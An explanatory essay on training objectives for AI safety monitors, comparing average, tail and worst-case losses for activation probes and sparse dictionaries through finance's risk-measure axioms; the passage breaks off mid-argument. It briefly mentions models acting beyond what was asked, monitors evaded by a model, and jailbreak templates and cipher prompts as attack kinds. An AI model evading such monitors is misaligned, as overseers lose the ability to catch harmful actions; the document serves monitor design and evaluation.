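# Average, Tail or Worst-Case Loss: Choosing a Training Objective for AI Safety Monitors

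## Monitors, losses and how to sum them up

A safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for danger and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors to catch users who want help with weapons or hacking and models that do things nobody asked for. Dangerous cases make up a tiny share of the traffic, and missing one can matter more than thousands of correct classifications.

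On each training example, a monitor incurs a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training adjusts the monitor's parameters to reduce these losses, but an optimizer can minimize only one number, so developers must choose how to combine them. The usual choice is the average. A developer who fears rare failures might prefer the mean of the worst few percent, or the single largest loss. Banks also condense a spread of possible losses into one figure. In finance, any rule that does this is called a risk measure.

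### Probes and dictionaries

The most obvious monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. It works fairly well, but if it is about as capable as the first model, it can double the running cost (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier that takes the first model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes are about a million times cheaper than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

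The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score p between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability of harm. The standard loss for such a score is cross-entropy:

loss = −log p if the example is harmful, and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless.

In both cases the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 2 if it is 14%. A confident mistake can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

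A sparse dictionary needs no labels of harm. It is a set of directions in the space of activations, chosen so that a few of them at a time, each with a suitable strength, add up to roughly any activation the model produces. Researchers usually learn the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, most of them zero, and then turns f back into an approximation x̂. In its textbook form the loss is

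loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the directions in use, and λ sets how much error the developer will accept for a shorter description. Developers hope that single directions match single concepts, so that a direction for deceit, for example, could work as a detector. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presented a new "turn-averaged" variant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer and different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description that an auditor can read, whereas a probe turns it into a score.

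Probes are now used outside research. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google runs on public versions of its Gemini model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a linear probe placed in front of a heavier classifier, which examines only what the probe flags. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI described a probe for hacking requests with some 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. A newer reason to use probes is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so reading their text may catch less than it used to. Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this makes monitoring activations more urgent.

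Probes are widely used, but trust in them is limited. At a 1% false-alarm rate on low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms reach users directly, and developers often send a probe's uncertain cases to a language model. The Reflection AI probe compared better in long agent sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in them, against 72.7% for a general-purpose language model, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On short, isolated requests, language models still did better at low false-alarm rates. The study did not test the probe against a model deliberately trying to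 evade it. More broadly, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

### Five summaries of the same losses

A monitor's losses on n examples, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, form its loss distribution. Five ways of summarizing this distribution as a single number recur in the debate over training objectives.

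- **Average loss** is (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ. Statisticians call minimizing it empirical risk minimization.
- **Value at risk (VaR)** at level α is the smallest number c such that at least a share α of the losses are no larger than c. It is a quantile.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level α is the mean of the worst 1 − α of the losses. Finance also calls it expected shortfall. An equivalent formula, which also covers the case where 1 − α does not pick out a whole number of examples, is the minimum over c of c + (1/(1 − α)) × the mean of max(ℓᵢ − c, 0).
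- **Tilted loss** with parameter t > 0 is (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ exp(t ℓᵢ)]. As t shrinks to zero it approaches the average, and as t grows it approaches the maximum.
- **Worst-case loss** is max ℓᵢ, the largest loss over a stated set. Here the set is the n examples, but it can also be a set of groups or of possible inputs.

Two made-up monitors, each tested on ten examples, illustrate the differences. Monitor A has a loss of 0.10 on nine examples and 2.0 on the other. Monitor B has a loss of 0.40 on all ten.

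| Summary | Monitor A | Monitor B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 0.40 | A |
| VaR at 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 2.00 | 0.40 | B |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | B |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.40 | B |

VaR gives the strangest result. Nine of A's ten losses are 0.10, so the 90% quantile is 0.10 whatever the tenth loss is. Raising the bad loss from 2 to 20 therefore leaves VaR unchanged, while the average rises from 0.29 to 2.09. Yet with the bad loss at 2, raising the level from 90% to 91% increases A's VaR from 0.10 to 2.0.

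CVaR and tilted loss each have an adjustable parameter, and whether A or B does better depends on the value the developer chooses. If the "tail" is the worst two-thirds of the examples, A's CVaR is 0.385 and A does better again. The tilted losses of A and B cross at a t of about 0.52. An argument for "training on the tail" is therefore of little use without a specified level.

The same choice determines how much each example affects training. Most training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and each example has a weight in each step. Under average loss, each of A's ten examples has 10% of the weight. Under CVaR of the worst tenth, or under the maximum, the one bad example has all of it. Tilted loss at t = 1 gives the bad example 43% and each of the others about 6%, while VaR gives the bad example no weight.

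### From scores to alarms

The monitor raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds a threshold, which the developer picks because none of these numbers determines it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that do not. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but increases the false positive rate.

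A lower loss does not always mean fewer errors, as monitors A and B show when their losses are converted back into scores. Suppose five of the ten examples are harmful and A's bad loss falls on one of these. A then scores four harmful examples at 0.90, the fifth at 0.135 and the harmless ones at 0.095. B scores every harmful example at 0.67 and every harmless one at 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, B makes no mistakes and A misses one harmful example in five, as its CVaR would suggest. But if A's threshold is lowered to 0.12, A makes no mistakes either. Cross-entropy measures how far each score is from the right label, while an alarm depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. Real scores rarely separate harmful and harmless examples this cleanly, but a lower tail loss still doesn't guarantee fewer misses at a given rate of false alarms.

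Developers make three separate decisions: what to minimize in training, how to set the threshold and how to grade the result. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on plain cross-entropy, summed over examples, which is minimized by the same parameters as the average. They then chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error on validation data, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent questions about security 2. The test score used the same weights. The training loss did not include these weights, but they did influence which probe was kept, because the team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and chose the version with the lowest weighted error.

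Alfano and colleagues instead adjusted the threshold until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions set off an alarm. They counted whole sessions because one false alarm can interrupt an innocent user's work. Error rates depend on the data as well as on the monitor and threshold. With the threshold fixed, 5.44% of the harmless test sessions set off an alarm, compared with only 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

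The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. AUROC, a common metric, is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues beat a prompted eight-billion-parameter language model on AUROC, but the language model beat the probes at a false positive rate of 1%. A lower loss does not guarantee a better test result either. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a language model as a classifier. It did as well on the test as some fully retrained models, even though its validation loss was much higher.

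### Tokens, examples, groups

The terms "average" and "maximum" also leave unclear what a developer averages or maximizes over. Summing up happens at three levels, and a finding about one level is easy to mistake for a finding about another.

The lowest level is the tokens within one input. A probe can score every token, but those scores must then be combined into a verdict on the whole text. Averaging them fails when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of such attacks. One probe that used the highest token score instead missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found averaging among the best methods, probably because the stakes of a conversation tend to depend on all of it. These results concern where in a text the evidence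 lies, and don't settle whether training should stress the average example or the worst one.

The highest-scoring token in a passage has the largest loss only if the passage is harmless. In a harmless passage of three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the highest score brings the largest loss, 2.3. If the same passage is harmful, the highest score brings the smallest loss, 0.1, because a high score is then correct. Alfano and colleagues describe this effect for the "chunk-max" loss, where a chunk is a labelled passage of a session. Training lowers the highest score in a harmless chunk, while a harmful chunk needs at least one high score. Their own probe uses a softer version, adapted from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. In harmful text, those are the tokens the probe already gets right. This weighting suits the labels, since a harmful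 passage can contain many innocent words, but it is close to the opposite of minimizing a tail.

The next level up is examples, and both teams average the loss over them. A probe can therefore take a maximum over tokens and still be trained on average loss. The five summaries above, and the dispute over which to minimize, mainly concern this level. Researchers must also choose what counts as one example. Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per chunk and with one label per session. The chunk labels made it better at finding where the harm occurred, and the session labels made it better at telling whether a session contained any.

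The top level is groups, such as harmful and harmless cases, user requests and model replies, or data from different sources. Alfano and colleagues gave the harmful and harmless classes equal weight in training, although harmless chunks outnumbered harmful ones by more than three to one. A stricter method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), averages the loss within each predefined group and minimizes the highest of those averages. Suppose monitor A's ten examples form one group, with an average loss of 0.29. If another group averages 0.35, training at that moment minimizes only the other group's loss, and the example in the first group with a loss of 2.0 has no influence.

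## What the risk-measure axioms require of a training objective

Bank supervisors use a risk measure to decide how much capital a bank must hold. Around 2000, nearly all banks and regulators used VaR for this. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. It calls a measure coherent if it has all four, which VaR does not.

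The four properties, or axioms, are monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Later work added law invariance and convexity, a weaker substitute for positive homogeneity and subadditivity. The reasons for these axioms concern money. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) defines the risk of a position as the cash that a bank must add before a supervisor will accept it. A developer cannot hold cross-entropy in reserve to cover a missed attack, so needs to check whether each reason still holds before applying it to a monitor. Below, L and M are two lists of losses on the same examples, and ρ(L) is the number that a risk measure assigns to L. The formulas here count losses as positive, whereas much of the finance literature counts gains as positive.

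### Comparing, shifting and rescaling losses

Monotonicity means that if L is at most M on every example, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). In finance, a position that never loses more than another should not need more capital. The same reasoning applies to monitors, since one that does at least as well as another on every example should not get a worse overall score.

A developer who dislikes uneven performance might minimize the average loss plus the variance of the losses, but this objective violates monotonicity. If a monitor has a loss of 3.0 on all ten of its examples, the sum is 3.0. If one of those losses falls to zero, the average drops to 2.7, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.81, so the sum rises to 3.51. The sum would rise to 3.6 if the objective used the standard deviation instead of the variance. Training on either sum would therefore penalize a pure improvement. *An axiomatic foundation for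 optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) uses the mean–variance criterion as its example of a measure that satisfies its other axioms but not monotonicity.

Translation invariance means that ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any constant c. In finance, this means that adding a million in cash to a position lowers the required capital by a million. The property is also useful for monitors, because adding a constant to every loss should not affect which parameters are best. It covers only offsets that are the same for every example. Some texts are so ambiguous that the best possible answer is a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the label is. Subtracting this floor from those examples alone changes every monitor's average loss by the same amount, which preserves the ranking by average but can change the ranking by CVaR or by the maximum, because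 examples with high floors take up much of the tail.

Positive homogeneity means that ρ(cL) = cρ(L) for any c above zero. Banks have two reasons to require it. Doubling a position should double its risk, and reporting in cents instead of euros should multiply every risk figure by 100. Föllmer and Weber question the first reason because it implies that an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size. Only the second reason applies to monitors, and it matters mostly for tilted loss.

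The tilted loss can rank two monitors differently when the units of the loss change. Cross-entropy, for example, is 1.44 times as large with logarithms to base 2 as with natural logarithms. In the previous section, monitor A had a loss of 0.10 on nine examples and 2.0 on one, and monitor B had 0.40 on all ten. With t = 0.4 and natural logarithms, A's tilted loss is 0.37 and B's is 0.40, so A is better. With the same t in base 2, A's is 0.60 and B's is 0.58, so B is better. Multiplying the losses by c affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying t by c, so a developer can always correct for a change of units by dividing t by c. But a value of t copied from a project with losses on another scale amounts to a different objective. Rankings by average, VaR, CVaR or maximum loss don't depend on the units.

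### Two channels that each fail 4% of the time

Subadditivity means that ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, illustrate it with the example of a bank that has several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the supervisor should be able to trust that the bank as a whole holds enough. They thought the axiom so basic that they refused to call VaR a risk measure.

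VaR is not subadditive. Suppose a bank makes two loans, and each has a 4% chance of losing one million, independently of the other. Each loan loses nothing 96% of the time, so its 95% VaR is zero. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. Since that is more than 5%, the 95% VaR of the pair is one million, and a bank that sets its capital by VaR would need a million for the pair but nothing for either loan alone.

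Suppose a company watches an AI agent through two channels, the commands it runs and the messages it sends, with a separate monitor on each. Each monitor fails independently on 4% of sessions and has a loss of 1 when it does. If the company approves any monitor whose 95% VaR is zero, both pass. But at least one fails in 7.84% of sessions, so the whole system would not pass the same test. With ten such channels, a third of sessions would contain a failure, and each monitor would still have a VaR of zero.

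How the failures overlap also matters. The table shows the two channels' total loss in three cases, next to the sum of the channels' separate values. Subadditivity fails wherever the entry for the total loss is larger than that sum.

| Measure of the total loss | Sum of separate values | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
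| VaR at 95% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.228 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

VaR is lowest when both monitors fail on the same sessions, which is the case a security team would fear most. Training on VaR would therefore reward overlapping failures.

Tilted loss also violates subadditivity, but for a reason that is easier to defend. As Föllmer and Weber note, it is additive when losses are independent. When failures coincide, the tilted loss of the total exceeds the sum of the separate tilted losses. A session in which both monitors fail may well be more than twice as bad as one in which a single monitor fails, because nothing is left to catch the agent. Subadditivity rules out that judgment whenever the session's loss is the sum of the two monitors' losses.

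The only part of the bank's reason that applies here is the upper bound on total loss. A developer who tests components separately can add up their CVaRs and know that the CVaR of the total loss is no higher. The same bound applies within a single training loss, so the CVaR of a sparse dictionary's loss cannot exceed the CVaR of its reconstruction error plus the CVaR of its sparsity penalty. Tilted loss gives no such bound unless the parts are independent or offset each other.

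Adding losses also assumes that the channels carry different dangers. If two monitors read the same channel and one alarm is enough, the system fails only when both monitors fail, which happens in 0.16% of sessions if their failures are independent. In that case, the sum of their losses is the wrong quantity to measure.

CVaR passes this test only if the developer computes it properly. A common shortcut averages all losses at or above the VaR. For either channel alone, the VaR is zero, so the shortcut averages every session and gives 0.04. For both together, the VaR is 1 and the shortcut gives 1.02, far above the 0.08 obtained by adding the two separate values. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, trace such failures to ties. When many losses equal the quantile, the shortcut includes more than the intended worst 5%. Such ties are common when developers grade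 monitors as simply right or wrong. Counting only part of the tied examples, as the formula in the previous section does, restores subadditivity.

### Mixtures, and which examples fail

Convexity means that ρ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(M) for any λ between 0 and 1. An investor who splits money between two positions should face no more risk than the weighted average of the two positions' risks. Convexity is a weaker requirement than coherence, because a convex measure need not be positively homogeneous. Föllmer and Weber note that, for monotone and translation-invariant measures, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. They treat convexity as the key requirement and find coherence less compelling. Convexity also has the stronger case for monitors, though more because of optimization than diversification.

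Law invariance means that ρ depends only on the loss distribution, so two monitors with the same losses on different examples get the same value of ρ. This is a natural assumption in finance, because losing a million on wheat is the same as losing a million on oil, and supervisors can estimate the distribution from past data. *Risk-Averse Classification* (2018) takes it for granted in machine learning as well, calling only law-invariant measures relevant to its problem.

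That is much less obvious for a safety monitor. Suppose five test examples concern weapons and five concern hacking, and a monitor has a loss of 2.0 on two of them and 0.10 on the rest. Both groups average 0.48 if each contains one of the high losses, but the weapons group averages 0.86 if it contains both. Group DRO rises from 0.48 to 0.86 between these cases, while every law-invariant measure stays the same. A developer who considers failures concentrated on weapons worse than failures spread across topics has good reason to give up law invariance. Developers already do so when they weight errors by type, as the Gemini team did when it chose its thresholds.

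### Every coherent measure is a worst-case average

The axioms look like a loose collection, but for coherent measures they come down to a single formula. Let q be a set of weights for the n examples, none negative and all adding up to 1. Every coherent measure has the form

ρ(L) = the maximum of Σ qᵢℓᵢ over all q in some set Q.

It is easy to check that the largest weighted average over a set of weightings q satisfies the four axioms. Raising a loss cannot lower any weighted average, adding c to every loss adds c to every weighted average, and multiplying every loss by a positive c multiplies every weighted average by c. Subadditivity holds because the q that gives L + M its highest average cannot give L a higher average than L's own worst q does, and the same is true for M. The theorem's main content is the converse, that any measure satisfying the four axioms comes from some such set.

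A measure that is monotone, translation invariant and convex, but perhaps not positively homogeneous, has the form

ρ(L) = the maximum over all q of [Σ qᵢℓᵢ − penalty(q)].

In finance, the weights represent alternative models of the economy, and the penalty determines how seriously to take each model. For a monitor, the weights represent alternative mixes of traffic. In the developer's data set, each of the n examples has weight 1/n, and the risk measure is the average loss under the least favourable mix. The average allows only one mix, the data as they are. The maximum allows every mix, including one that puts all the weight on a single example. Group DRO allows any mix of the predefined groups but keeps the proportions within each group fixed.

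For CVaR at level α, the set contains every q that gives no example more than 1/(1 − α) times its normal weight. At 95%, that limit is 20 times. The worst mix gives the maximum weight, 1/((1 − α)n), to each example in turn, from the largest loss down, until the weights add up to 1. The last example may get less, since it takes whatever weight remains. The average loss under this mix is the mean of the worst 1 − α of the losses.

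Tilted loss has no cap. Its penalty is (1/t) Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ), which is the relative entropy between the new mix and the original data, divided by t. Relative entropy is zero when the weights are all 1/n and grows as they become more uneven. To find the worst mix, set the derivative of

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − (1/t) Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ)

equal to the same constant for every i, because the weights must add up to 1. This gives ℓᵢ − (1/t) log(nqᵢ) = constant, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(tℓᵢ). Putting these weights back into the expression leaves (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ exp(tℓᵢ)], the tilted loss. For monitor A at t = 1, the worst mix puts 43% of the weight on the one bad example. The weighted average is then 0.91, the penalty is 0.36, and the difference is A's tilted loss of 0.55.

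The 43% is also the bad example's weight in a training step, as the previous section reported. The two match because, when the worst mix is unique, the measure's slope with respect to each example's loss is that example's weight in the mix. Training on a coherent or convex measure therefore amounts to finding the worst mix for the current monitor, taking a step to reduce the average loss under that mix, and repeating.

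The mixes in the formula only reweight examples that the developer has, so an attack missing from the data has no weight in any of them. *Risk-Averse Classification* interprets the formula as robustness to changes in the distribution of the data, but that robustness does not cover such attacks.

### Building law-invariant measures from CVaRs

Requiring law invariance as well as coherence narrows the choice further. Shigeo Kusuoka showed in 2001 that every measure with both properties is the largest value over some set of mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. Föllmer and Weber's version of the theorem assumes a probability space that can be divided as finely as one likes, which excludes finite data sets, but a short argument gives the same result for n equally weighted examples.

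Law invariance means that shuffling the losses among the examples does not change the risk. So if Q contains q, we can add every reordering of q's weights to Q without changing it. The worst order pairs the largest weight with the largest loss, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This gives a weighted sum of the ranked losses, with weights that never increase from the largest loss to the smallest. Any such sum is a mixture of averages of the top k losses, for different values of k.

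With three examples and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the losses from largest to smallest, for instance, the weighted sum equals 0.2 times the largest loss, plus 0.2 times the average of the top two, plus 0.6 times the average of all three. The largest loss then has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, as it should. Each top-k average is a CVaR. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe the top-k average as a training objective that runs from the maximum loss at k = 1 to the plain average at k = n.

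*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) connects these measures to a model's performance on the subpopulation where it does worst. CVaR at 95% is the average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the data, whatever its members have in common. Unlike Group DRO, CVaR doesn't require the groups to be defined in advance. A mixture of CVaRs accounts for subpopulations of several sizes at once.

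A developer can check whether the choice of risk measure could affect the ranking of two monitors by plotting each monitor's CVaR against the CVaR level. If one monitor's CVaR is no higher than the other's at every level, no law-invariant convex measure ranks it as worse, so the developer doesn't need to choose among those measures to compare the pair. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) likewise says that most meaningful measures will agree when one option dominates another. The curves for A and B cross, so which monitor ranks better depends on the measure.

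### Which objective has which property

The table lists the results for the six objectives. For Group DRO, the groups are fixed in advance, and the losses are those of individual examples.

| Property | Average | VaR | CVaR | Tilted loss | Maximum | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Translation invariant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
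| Positively homogeneous | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Subadditive | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Convex | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Law invariant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

VaR is the only one of these measures that is not convex. A developer who wants a quantile-based objective but needs convexity can replace it with CVaR, which is the smallest law-invariant convex risk measure that is never below VaR at the same level. VaR does have strengths, including low sensitivity to a few extreme losses, and banking regulators took a long time to move away from it.

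Group DRO's one "no" depends on what counts as a loss. If the developer treats each group's average as a single loss and weights all groups equally, Group DRO is the maximum of these losses, and it no longer matters which group is the worst. Other risk measures can then replace the maximum. In *Fairness risk measures* (2019), Williamson and Menon set out axioms for combining subgroup losses, found that these led to the risk measures used in finance, and proposed minimizing the CVaR of the subgroup losses. With twenty equally weighted groups and a 10% tail, this is the average loss of the two worst groups, which lies between Group DRO's maximum and the overall average.

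### What convexity is worth in training

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If no small change to the parameters lowers a convex function, no larger change will either. The cross-entropy of a linear probe is convex in the probe's weights. The risk measure combines the individual losses into a single number, and its choice determines whether that number is also convex in the weights.

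If ρ is monotone and convex, the training objective is convex in the probe's weights. Cross-entropy is convex, so a probe with weights halfway between those of two other probes has, on every example, a loss no greater than the average of their losses. By monotonicity, its risk is at most the risk of those averaged losses, which by convexity of ρ is at most the average of the other two probes' risks. The same steps work for any other point between the two sets of weights. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) states the corresponding rule for nested risk measures, that applying a convex and monotone outer measure to convex inner measures gives a convex measure. A developer could thus take the CVaR within each group and the maximum across groups without losing convexity.

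The argument needs both monotonicity and convexity. Holland and Tanabe warn that the average plus the standard deviation of the losses may not be convex in the parameters, even if each loss is. The standard deviation is a convex function of the losses, but the sum is not monotone, as the example with ten losses of 3.0 showed, so the first step of the argument fails. Holland and Tanabe also note that quantiles are easy to compute but hard to minimize, and suggest using them to evaluate models instead.

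The convexity guarantee holds when a linear probe's output is averaged over the tokens of a text, but not when the probe takes the highest token score. The highest of several linear scores is convex in the weights, so the loss stays convex on harmless text, where it rises with the score. On harmful text the loss falls as the score rises, and convexity is lost. Training such a probe can therefore produce different weights from different starting points, whatever the risk measure.

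Convexity has a second benefit, which applies to any probe. Suppose a developer trains several probes and averages their logits, the outputs before they are converted to scores between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy is convex in the logit, so the combined probe's loss on each example is at most the average of the separate probes' losses. By the same argument as before, the combined probe's CVaR, tilted loss or maximum loss is at most the mean of the separate probes' values on the same data. It can still be higher than the best single probe's value.

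VaR lacks this guarantee. Suppose two probes are each badly wrong on a different 4% of harmful examples, with a logit of −10, and right on all the others, with a logit of 2. Each has a 95% VaR of 0.13. Averaging their logits gives −4 on 8% of the examples, and the VaR rises to 4.02, while the CVaR of the worst 5% falls from 8.03 to 4.02. VaR rises because averaging spreads the mistakes over more examples, even though it also makes the worst ones milder.

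Sparse dictionaries lose the first benefit because training has to find both the directions and their strengths, and the reconstruction multiplies the two. In the smallest case, one direction d and one strength f have to reproduce the number 1, with an error of (1 − df)². The error is zero at d = f = 1 and at d = f = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at d = f = 0. No risk measure can remove this bump, because it is in the loss of a single example. Sparse dictionaries keep part of the second benefit, because squared error is convex in the reconstruction. If the reconstructions of several dictionaries are averaged, the CVaR of the error is at most the mean of their separate CVaRs, though the combined description may use many more directions.

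### What the axioms leave open

Monotonicity excludes the average plus a penalty for variance, and convexity excludes VaR. Few developers would train a monitor on either, so these exclusions are unlikely to matter much to them. The debate is about the remaining candidates.

Requiring full coherence would also exclude tilted loss, even though the average and the maximum, at the two ends of its range, are both coherent. Everything between them is not, except in trivial cases where all the losses are equal. Tilted loss fails because it depends on the units of the loss, which a developer can handle by stating the scale, and because it puts extra weight on coinciding failures, which a developer may want. Its lack of coherence is therefore a weak reason to reject it as an objective.

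Blier-Wong and colleagues show what a choice between CVaR and tilted loss involves. They study a family of measures of the form

ρ(L) = the minimum over m of [m + the mean of φ(ℓᵢ − m)],

where φ is a convex function that penalizes whatever part of the loss exceeds or falls short of m. Setting φ(x) = x gives the average, max(x, 0)/(1 − α) gives CVaR, and (exp(tx) − 1)/t gives tilted loss. The maximum belongs to the family too. The axiom they use to single out this family concerns two institutions that toss a coin for two losses and compensate each other with side payments. It has no clear counterpart for monitors, whose examples cannot pay one another. The further axioms that separate the members of the family do have one.

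One of these axioms, fair-coin independence, requires that mixing two losses half and half with the same third loss leave their ranking unchanged. For a monitor, this mixing corresponds to adding examples to a test set. Suppose a developer adds ten new examples to the ten on which A and B were compared, and both monitors have a loss of 3.0 on every new one. Both do equally well on the new examples, so the ranking should not change. Tilted loss preserves it at any t. Under CVaR of the worst tenth, B was far ahead on the original ten examples, at 0.40 against 2.00 for A. With the new examples added, the worst tenth consists of two of them, so both monitors score 3.00 even though they still differ on the original ten.

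Among the monotone objectives in this family, only CVaR, the maximum, and mixtures of either with the average satisfy positive homogeneity, and only tilted loss and the average satisfy fair-coin independence. Only the average satisfies both. A developer who chooses another monotone objective from the family has to accept either that it depends on the units of the loss or that its rankings can depend on examples that both monitors handle equally well.

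That is a modest argument for the average, and coherence does not strengthen it. The average and the maximum both satisfy all six properties in the table, yet they rank monitors A and B differently. Every law-invariant coherent measure lies between these two. Choosing a measure means choosing the set Q, and so deciding how far real traffic may depart from the training data. The axioms allow every answer from "not at all" to "any mix of the examples we have".

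## The case for minimizing average loss

If one input in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor that scores everything near zero has a very low average loss but catches nothing. Minimizing average loss can still be defended because, under the right conditions, it gives the best possible ranking of inputs from most to least suspicious. The developer can then account for how rare harmful inputs are, and how harmful a miss would be, by moving the threshold that determines how far down the ranking the alarms go.

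### Ranking by likelihood ratio

The argument rests on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits to a 1933 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. An input's likelihood ratio is how common it is among harmful cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. According to the lemma, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold catches at least as many harmful cases as any other monitor with the same false positive rate.

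Suppose 50% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones contain a known jailbreak template, a stock text for getting round a model's refusals. Another 30% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones are in cipher, and the rest are plain text. The likelihood ratios are 50 for templates, 10 for cipher and about 0.2 for plain text. If the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor can flag all the templates and catch half of the attacks, or flag a random third of the cipher prompts and catch only 10%. The general proof uses the same comparison to show that if a monitor flags some inputs while letting through others with a higher ratio, swapping them catches more attacks at the same false positive rate.

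Raising the allowed false positive rate changes the threshold but not the ranking. At 4%, the monitor flags both templates and cipher and catches 80% of attacks. The same ranking is therefore optimal at every false positive rate. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) adds the converse, that a score is optimal at every rate only if it is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio.

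Rarity and cost enter when the developer picks the threshold. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the cheapest policy is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(share of harmless inputs × cost of a false alarm) / (share of harmful inputs × cost of a miss).

If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 20, and the monitor should flag only the templates. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2, and the monitor should flag the cipher prompts too.

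The lemma assumes a fixed mix of attacks. If 10% of attackers instead used the template and 70% used cipher, the ratios would become 10 and 23, and the old ranking would put the two in the wrong order.

### What average log loss estimates

Developers rarely know the likelihood ratio, but cross-entropy, also called log loss, lets them estimate a score that ranks inputs in the same order. Take all inputs of one kind, of which a share q is harmful, and give them the same score p. Their average loss is

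−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its slope is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q, so the best score is the true probability of harm. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. With enough data and a classifier flexible enough to score each kind of input separately, minimizing the average loss therefore yields the probability of harm for each kind.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm equal the likelihood ratio times the ratio of harmful to harmless examples in the data. That second ratio is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by probability or by likelihood ratio gives the same order. A developer can therefore train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts even if only one in 10,000 real prompts is an attack. A score of 0.9 on the balanced data then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.09%, but the order does not change. Counting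 every harmful example ten times multiplies all the odds by ten, which also preserves the order. For a classifier this flexible, weighting the two classes has the same effect as changing the threshold.

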